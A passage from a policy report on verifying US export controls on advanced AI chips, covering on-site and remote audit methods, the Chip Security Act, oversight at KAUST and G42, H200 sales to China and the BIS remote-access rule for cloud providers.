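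Importers' payments for private audits would grow automatically with the number of chips, while BIS has to wait for Congress to increase its funding. This is a better argument for private auditors than the budget alone. Large inspection companies also already have staff in the relevant countries. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run it.

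They also expect competing firms to invent cheaper ways of detecting diversion, so they call their cost estimate an upper bound. But a firm can also cut its costs by inspecting less carefully, and BIS officials in Washington could have trouble telling which it had done. A government inspectorate funded by a fee on importers would avoid much of that problem, though it would probably take longer to build.

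### Checking the chips in person

Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of the possible methods, though only judgements, are the most detailed guide to what an auditor could do. They considered three kinds of opponent: state-backed organisations, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to resell chips. A highly rated method should be hard for any of them to evade. Several of the methods have never been tested in export enforcement.

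They rate on-site inspection high, but an inspector first needs a reliable list of what should be there. BIS's existing records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are in the building today. Export rules don't require most companies to keep inventory logs. Even without a reliable list, an inspector could notice that a building was far too small for the chips that had supposedly gone into it.

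On arrival, the inspector would compare serial numbers with the list. The inspector would need to do more than count boxes and read labels, since a 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers staged an inspection using dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of the people present, checking the labels for tampering, and testing that the machines work. Requesting hardware attestation from a running chip is a stronger check, because a dummy cannot produce the cryptographic reply.

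Inspectors would test only a sample, and whether that is enough depends on how much has gone missing:

chance of finding a fake = 1 − (share of servers that are genuine)^(number tested)

If a company has replaced 100 of its 1,000 servers with dummies, an auditor who tests 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it has replaced only ten, the chance drops to 18%. Sampling is likely to expose a company that has sold a large part of its stock, but one that sells a few servers at a time could escape notice for much longer.

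The inspector must also be looking for signs of smuggling. Epoch's list of cases includes a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### Checking the chips from a distance

Tracing documents is the weakest of the location checks. An auditor picks a sample of chips and follows them through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts to the final building. Language models could automate much of this work by reading the documents. But smugglers can forge documents, and chips are hard to trace once they reach small foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

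Video is rated medium. Fixed cameras can monitor the data centre continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do in nuclear plants, or an employee can walk around with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The main danger is a fake video feed made with AI. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Each fixed camera can also carry a cryptographic certificate and be placed in view of another camera, which would record anyone tampering with it.

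Under a system of random returns, BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A company that had sold its chips in China would struggle to produce the right ones in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly, though it is new and would need the register, secure storage and staff who can recognise a chip with a swapped serial number. They suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

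They also argue that returns would hardly disrupt data centres, which already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The argument is stronger for large sites than for small ones. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and twenty return requests would add only about 4%. A site with 2,000 chips would replace about nine, so twenty requests would more than triple its replacements. Lending the owner a spare from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would reduce the disruption.

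Measuring signal delay is the only one of these methods that could check every connected chip without anyone visiting or opening a server. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Guangzhou, so a chip in Guangzhou would take at least about 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A response within two milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Guangzhou. The method is less decisive near a border, where a legal and an illegal location may be only a few kilometres apart, so verifiers would need more servers there.

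Developing the software would cost less than $1 million, and running the network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald also rate this method highly, and researchers have built a basic version for the H100. But smugglers have ways to fake a chip's location. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light, so a verifier may assume a speed below that of light to get a more precise location. A smuggler with a fast private line could then make a distant chip look closer than it is. Someone who took control of one of the measuring servers could also invent the results.

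A chip that does not respond may be in storage, broken or smuggled to China, and someone has to visit the site to find out which. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest combining methods, starting with constant checks of signal delays, then regular video checks, and visits for high-risk exports or where something looks wrong. This would also help with small sites, because auditors could use evidence to choose where to go.

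Inspectors who rely on visits to known sites can miss violations elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip auditors are in a somewhat better position, since chips missing from a declared site are evidence of a violation. But the auditors would learn nothing about chips that entered the black market before the auditing programme began.

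### Checking who owns the buyer

Ownership checks come before the sale, so they can prevent a diversion that a later inspection could only discover. Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would add the ultimate owners, the parent and subsidiary companies, the directors and the addresses where the chips will go. The exporter or an auditor would then check the names against the government's lists of restricted companies and people.

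An auditor could separately check that exporters were doing this properly. BIS would compare the reports with shipping records and flag any large customer without a report, because an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not disclose that a customer had crossed the reporting threshold.

Both methods get only a medium rating. If a shell company's false answers match the public records, an auditor will find nothing wrong with the exporter's file. Location checks are more useful in that case, because the chips still have a physical location that can be checked. Neither document checks nor location checks show who is renting the chips once they are installed. Finding that out requires records of each customer's computing.

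### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

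The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a choice of security mechanisms, although many accounts describe the bill as a chip-tracking law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition of a security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Signal-based tracking is another option, so the department could satisfy the law with accredited auditors, software, or both. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

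Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. A company that knows when the auditor is coming can borrow or fake the missing equipment. The objection is sound, and Aarne and Grunewald also treat random visits as the basic standard. But the wording permits random visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its rules. Rehman also thinks the department's one-year deadline to act is much too long.

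The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

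The bill was not yet law in early December, but it had become much more likely to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little and would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though the White House could still press for changes.

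### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November, three days before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The software is meant to let these companies prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

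The customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data about the chips to Nvidia. The service can check cryptographically every day that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia says these identity checks work on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation. Epoch estimates that Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, made up about 83% of those smuggled in 2024.

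Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a method to check chips' location by measuring delays between the chips and its own servers. Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement will begin or exactly how location checks will work during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Honest customers will probably accept the software if it gets them chips sooner. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install it if that helped with approvals. But he complained that the new American rules were already adding work for customers who had passed every check. An independent auditor could also use the software's reports to decide which sites to visit.

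Nvidia is a less convincing auditor on its own. It knows more about its chips than anyone else and can refuse to sell a customer more of them, a stronger penalty than any private auditor could threaten. But it loses sales when it cuts off a customer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply with the guidelines.

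## Private verifiers written into US export licences

Accredited export auditors are still a proposal, but BIS has already made private checks a condition of some chip sales. At a Saudi university, a consultant approved by the Commerce Department oversees who uses a supercomputer and what they use it for. For sales to China, a January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory to test the chips before they leave the United States, but the laboratory does not check them after export.

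BIS can also remove such conditions quickly. In July 2026 it let G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), buy advanced chips without the licences that had set the company's security conditions.

### The consultant at KAUST

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs Shaheen III, the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. BIS attached conditions to the licence for KAUST's advanced chips, and the management consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal oversees the university's compliance as a "third-party security consultant". Much of what is public about the arrangement comes from the firm's white paper *Verifying the Stack*, published in July 2026.

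The paper discloses Alvarez & Marsal's interest. The firm holds the KAUST role, and its team helped design G42's controls while working at another firm. The paper also proposes making such consultants a regular part of export licensing, which would presumably bring the firm more work.

BIS does not publish individual licences, so the exact conditions are not known. The white paper describes a general design that KAUST and G42 apply in different ways:

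| What the operator controls | How |
|---|---|
| Users | Checks each person's identity and affiliations before giving access, including access over the internet |
| Projects | Reviews each proposal, approves that project alone and monitors the work for forbidden uses |
| Staff | Checks backgrounds, limits access to those who need it and watches for unusual behaviour |
| Ownership | Identifies the ultimate owners and screens foreign investors |
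| Inventory | Tracks equipment by serial number from purchase to disposal and recounts it periodically |
| Model weights | Restricts the export of the numbers that make up a trained model |

Suppose a visiting researcher wants to use Shaheen III to train a model that predicts the properties of new alloys. KAUST's export compliance team first checks the researcher against lists of restricted people and organisations. A multidisciplinary committee, which has evaluated research computing at KAUST since 2009, then considers the proposal. If the committee approves it, the researcher can use the machine only for that project, and might need further permission to take the trained model out of the country.

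The university's recruitment notices support part of this account. KAUST's *Export Compliance Coordinator* notice describes a team in the general counsel's office that keeps records and tracking systems for Shaheen III, and KAUST has also advertised for a manager to screen people who want access. Neither notice shows how often the team refuses access.

In the white paper's design, the operator continuously collects evidence of its own compliance and must report anything suspicious. The consultant independently checks that evidence and reports its findings to BIS, the licensing authority. This is an improvement on an ordinary security consultant, who reports only to the client.

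The consultant's independence is less secure. Alvarez & Marsal counts the consultant's fees among the operator's costs, which suggests that KAUST pays for its own oversight. Commerce's approval helps, but Gujarat's auditors had official approval too. The white paper also recommends involving the outside verifier "from design through operations", so a firm that helped design the controls would be judging its own work. It leaves conflicts of interest for others to settle.

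If KAUST breached its licence, it could lose the licence and its access to future chips, which it will want for upgrading its supercomputer. BIS can also impose large fines. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment, the second-largest civil penalty in its history. It is less clear what the consultant would lose. Commerce could presumably withdraw its approval of the consultant, but the white paper treats the division of legal liability between operator, consultant and manufacturer as unsettled.

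### What the consultant can learn about end use

KAUST's arrangement goes further than an export audit because it covers users and projects as well as the location of the chips. Even so, Alvarez & Marsal concedes that checking end use is "only partially solved". A verifier could inspect the computer's inputs and outputs, but that would expose customers' confidential data and might break data-protection law. It could instead infer the use from measurements of the workload, but those methods are still immature.

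An approved customer may also run a service for customers of its own. If a software company rents chips from G42 and sells an AI service to a thousand businesses, G42 may know the software company well but know nothing about those businesses. The white paper calls this vicarious use and describes it as hard to observe in real time.

A university has an easier job because its researchers are used to describing their projects to a committee before they get time on a supercomputer, and they usually intend to publish the results. A bank or a drug company renting from a commercial cloud provider would be much less willing to explain what it was computing.

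The white paper's evidence that the system works is mostly about performance. It cites Shaheen III's rank among the world's fastest computers (22nd in June 2026), the research done on it, and the Arabic and medical language models that G42 has produced. These examples show that strict controls need not stop useful work, but not that the controls would catch a forbidden user. The paper gives no figures for rejected applicants, violations found or attempts to test the system with a fake customer.

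### Twelve to 36 months and a few per cent of the cost

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified operation at scale. It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost of ownership, which covers running the system as well as buying it. The firm gives no data to support either estimate, and because it sells this service, it has a reason to make the cost look acceptable.

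As a rough illustration, 35,000 chips at $50,000 each would cost $1.75 billion. Between 1% and 9% of that is $17.5 million to $158 million, even before counting buildings and electricity. Aarne and Grunewald's export auditors would cost less than $90,000 a year for the same chips. The comparison is unfair to the consultant, since the larger sum also pays for measures such as network security and staff screening, some of which any careful operator would buy anyway. But it suggests that governments could afford to require export audits almost everywhere and full oversight only at the riskiest sites. The white paper likewise recommends lighter checks for routine sales.

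The delay may matter more than the money. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), and such a data centre would hold roughly 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If an operator began its compliance work when construction started, and the work took 12 months, it might lose no time. If the work took 36 months, the building would sit unused for more than a year while the chips meant for it became outdated.

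The firm considers skilled people the main bottleneck, because few understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering. FTI Consulting's *Securing AI, HPC and Emerging Technologies* shows that at least one competitor offers similar services, including checks on chips in transit and logs of how customers use them. The white paper also acknowledges that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, such as the backing of heads of state and years to plan, which most other buyers would lack.

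### G42 and its regulated technology environment

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. Commerce did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) mentions publishing them as one way to give other Gulf buyers a clear roadmap.

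G42 announced that its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of technical and compliance controls, would govern the chips and that it had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. Alvarez & Marsal says G42 developed the system with both governments. G42 relies more on automated controls built into its computing platform than KAUST, which relies mainly on committees and staff.

G42 promised more in February 2026. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the company planned to verify the chips' location, track them cryptographically and monitor their use continuously. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system would give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using the clusters improperly. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that he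 also called it a voluntary pilot.

Helberg's testimony officially supports the plan, but he was describing something G42 had announced the day before, not the results of an inspection. American officials would also be looking at data from a system that G42 had built and operated, so they would need an independent check, such as surprise visits or test customers, to know that the data were complete.

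The system had little time to be tested under licence. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 by July 2026, the month BIS changed the rules for the UAE. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. It does the same for UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

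US law still forbids supplying certain military and weapons users, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. But the limits on remote access from China were conditions of the export licences, so they ended when the licences did, as Just Security points out. BIS did not issue a broader rule on remote access by Chinese companies until November.

G42 still has a reason to comply. Its exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless it and Core42 become American companies or get new approval from BIS, which considers an applicant's compliance record in similar decisions. Export-control experts do not know what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that it could mean registering in a US state or selling a majority stake to American investors.

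Verification does not seem to have been the main reason for the change. G42 presented its security as "gold-standard" during the October 2025 licence talks, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, but approvals remained slow. The exemption came after the UAE joined the war against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, had also agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. However much each of these factors mattered, an operator that spends three years and tens of millions of dollars on verification cannot be sure that a rival won't get the same chips through diplomacy.

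### Conditions on selling the H200 to China

The H200 is an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's newest. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to sell it to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case decisions for chips below two limits.

One limit is on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

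TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. The chip must also move data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Faster chips, including Blackwell, remain under a presumption of denial.

An exporter has to give BIS nine certifications, which cover the following:

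| Subject | Condition | Main source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | Sales will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them | Exporter |
| Quantity | China and Macau receive no more than half as much computing capacity, in that model, as US customers | Exporter |
| Performance | The exporter declares the chip's specifications, and a laboratory reviews every shipment before export | Exporter and laboratory |
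| Forbidden users | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no remote access for restricted parties | Exporter, relying on the buyer |
| Customer checks | The buyer describes how it screens customers to prevent forbidden remote access | Buyer |
| Remote users | The exporter lists intended cloud customers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places | Buyer |
| Trained models | A cloud provider will not pass model weights to undisclosed users without BIS permission, or let restricted parties use the models remotely | Buyer |
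| Site security | The exporter describes the buyer's physical security | Buyer |

A Chinese cloud provider is therefore responsible for most of the checks on its own customers. Nearly all of those customers would belong on the list of remote users, and a large provider gains and loses customers every day. BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require the buyer to admit an outside inspector.

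Saif Khan, a former White House official, expected the customer checks to be hard to enforce, according to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points to diversion, shell companies and China's deliberate linking of civilian and military technology. Because of this linking, a customer that looks commercial may be doing military work.

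A Chinese provider may also have more to fear from its own government than from BIS. If it refused to rent chips to a state laboratory with military ties because American rules forbade it, it could have difficulty justifying that decision to Chinese officials.

### What a laboratory can establish

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the work there. No Chinese company may control it, and it may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample of the chips, but it chooses the sample itself, so the exporter cannot supply chips prepared for the test.

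The rule does not set a sample size. Testing a single chip would reveal a fraud involving the whole shipment. If only 1% of the chips in a large shipment were more powerful than the exporter had declared, a laboratory that tested 100 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and testing 300 would raise that to 95%.

Private laboratories do this kind of job well because a chip's speed is a physical property, and BIS could check a result by sending the same chip to a second laboratory. The exporter still chooses and pays the laboratory, but BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory would then have to find another before BIS would consider their applications case by case.

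The laboratory can certify a chip's processing power, memory and the speed of its connections to other chips, but not how many chips the buyer will connect together, which building they will end up in, or who will rent them a year later.

The test may also have been meant to raise revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could have shipped it straight to China. Testing in the United States requires Nvidia to import the chips first, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains. Many people saw this as the requirement's main purpose, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. At a price of $27,000 a chip, the tariff would be about $6,750, surely far more than the test costs.

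Chinese officials also reportedly feared that chips passing through the United States for testing might have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A test done there by an American company was unlikely to reassure them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the measurements named in the rule all concern performance.

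### Few chips delivered, then none

In early February, the government was ready to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not agreed to the customer checks as drafted. Nvidia said it was an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its own because its customers would have to carry them out (Freifeld, 2026, *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*). A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to keep them, he deferred to President Trump (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*).

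Nvidia's complaint had merit, because the company can test and count its chips but relies on the buyer to say who is using them after delivery. The insurers that had to collect price attestations for Russian oil made much the same complaint.

A Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler called exports so far "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was holding up the trade because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Beijing did not approve the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August,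 according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Sales then grew quickly for a short time. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all of it had come from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 89,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

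It is unknown whether the buyers kept the conditions. The official statements and press reports cover the number of chips sold, but not inspections of Chinese data centres or penalties for breaking the terms. No one appears to have publicly named a laboratory that did the testing. Sales were low mostly because of Beijing's import limits, so they are not evidence that the conditions worked.

### Who can still look after delivery

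| | KAUST | G42 | Chinese buyers of the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks users | The university, with a consultant overseeing it | G42 | The buyer |
| Outside access after delivery | The consultant can check users, projects and inventory | G42 planned to share a view of its chips with US officials | None required by the rule |
| Position in late 2026 | Consultant in place as of July | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

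The closest oversight thus applies to a Saudi university, while companies in China, the main target of the controls, face no required outside inspection after delivery. KAUST accepted a consultant because it wanted American chips and had no equally good alternative. China would be very unlikely to let an American consultant examine the customers of its largest technology companies, so BIS settled for a test it could carry out in the United States.

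BIS can still threaten to refuse a Chinese buyer more chips, but the threat works only if the buyer expects to get more. Several Chinese companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. With Beijing restricting imports and Nvidia no longer shipping, they have little to lose by ignoring the conditions on the chips they already have. KAUST, by contrast, will probably need BIS's approval again for its next supercomputer.

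About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, and small quantities had already reached mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A server with eight H200s was selling there for about $900,000. That is more than $110,000 per chip including the rest of the server, or about four times the $27,000 price, so anyone with access to the warehouses has a strong incentive to sell. Another laboratory test would not help, but an auditor with a list of serial numbers could find out how many chips are still in storage. The January rule does not provide for such an audit.

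## Cloud providers as gatekeepers under the US remote-access rule

BIS has little control over an H200 once a Chinese company has it. If the company instead rents a chip in Malaysia, the cloud provider keeps the chip and can close the account mid-job. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies on this control. It requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting out more computing power than about 758 H100 chips provide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. But a provider may not know about the chips a customer rents elsewhere, and it will have trouble finding out what the customer uses any of its rented chips for.

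### Customer checks and the four roles

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of compute to check their customers as banks do. The checks would apply only above a threshold, so most customers would never notice them. Officials would adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

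Egan and Heim thought customer checks by cloud providers would be more precise than controls on chip sales. A buyer gets all the computing a chip will ever do, while a provider can cap a customer's use and suspend access at any time. But customers who objected to the checks could switch to a provider in another country, so Egan and Heim also wanted other governments to adopt them.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and colleagues published the following year, gives cloud providers four roles. The November rule uses three of them.

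| Role | What the provider does | Closest part of the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects chips and customers' models from theft | None of the main provisions |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their use of compute | Evidence of customer checks, which chip suppliers must be able to produce |
| Verifier | Checks whether what customers say is true | Checks on who owns and controls each customer |
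| Enforcer | Refuses or stops service when a customer breaks a rule | No service above the limit without a licence |

Egan and Heim originally proposed that officials should know about anyone developing the most powerful models, whereas the rule applies based on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters. It covers a Chinese carmaker training a driving model, but not an American start-up training a far more dangerous one.

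### When a data centre needs a licence

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) defines aggregate TPP as the combined total processing performance of all the covered chips in a group.

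These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese for this purpose.

According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the computing power that these companies can use, not the size of the data centre. A German data centre with 50,000 H100s could therefore rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer without needing a licence under this provision. It is less clear whether it could rent 500 each to two unrelated Chinese customers. Katten describes the limit as applying to "a" company and advises providers to keep a total for each customer group, while WilmerHale and Legal 500 write of "companies". If the limit applies to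 the companies' combined use, this data centre would exceed it.

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings.

The rule also covers indirect customers. Suppose a software company in Singapore, with no Chinese owners, rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese bank. The rule applies because the computing is for a Chinese company, even though the data centre's direct customer is Singaporean. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same applies if the software company helps to train the bank's model or supplies its own model to the bank.

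A data centre that begins serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, even if its chips arrived long ago, because BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The owner or operator has to apply. Data centres that were doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. BIS will consider applications case by case. It had earlier approved H200 purchases almost a hundred times the size of the rental limit, so it may well approve some large rentals too.

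The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. For example, TikTok's owner could use rented chips to choose which videos to show people, but not to generate videos. The supplier must report the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks it made. Katten points out that BIS's text contradicts itself, because the introduction suggests that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

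Papers written before November 2026 often describe cloud rental as a way around the chip controls. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, called it a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies. That description is out of date for large rentals abroad but may still be true inside the United States, because the rule applies to chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country, and chips in US data centres have not been. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and a large user of data centres in Malaysia.

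### How much computing 758 chips can do

The H100 and H200 have the same processing speed, and so the same TPP of about 15,800. At that figure, 758 chips would reach the 12 million TPP limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so around 330 of them would reach the limit, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

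TPP is a measure of speed. To find out how much work the chips could do, assume that they run at 40% of their peak for 30 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training:

758 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The table shows how long the same chips would need for larger and smaller jobs.

| Amount of training | Time on 758 H100s |
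|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on biological models | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024, which by its developer's count took 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's law on frontier models applies | 10 years |

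The DeepSeek row is based on chip-hours, since the company used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. The threshold seems low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model without a licence, though it could still train a capable smaller one. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never came into force in practice, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

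The limit is on speed, so the length of a rental doesn't matter. A customer who rents 1,400 chips for a month is above the limit, while one who rents 700 chips for a year is below it despite doing six times as much computing. A limit on total FLOP would better fit the concern about training. But a supplier has to decide before shipping the chips whether it needs a licence, and counting chips is much easier than predicting how long someone will use them.

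### Suppliers have to ask about their customers' customers

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that in export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of that use. The supplier must also get information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

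If a data centre in Thailand orders 2,000 chips from a Taiwanese server maker but says its customer list is confidential, the server maker now has to get better answers, apply for a licence or give up the sale. In the past, it might have accepted the data centre's response and shipped the order. Thailand is one of five countries where most chip imports need a licence anyway, but the server maker would have the same duty to ask if the data centre were in France.

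Insurers under the Russian price cap could protect themselves by collecting signed attestations, even though they had no way to check them. A chip supplier with no information is in a weaker position, but the presumption helps BIS little if the data centre sends the supplier a complete and convincing set of false records. BIS would then have to show that the supplier should have been suspicious. Experience with the price cap suggests that dishonest customers will soon learn which documents they need.

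Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing about the limit. The data centre therefore cannot easily claim it didn't know, and neither can a second-hand buyer of the chips, provided each seller passes the warning on. WilmerHale notes that operators can be liable even if they had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt from this control.

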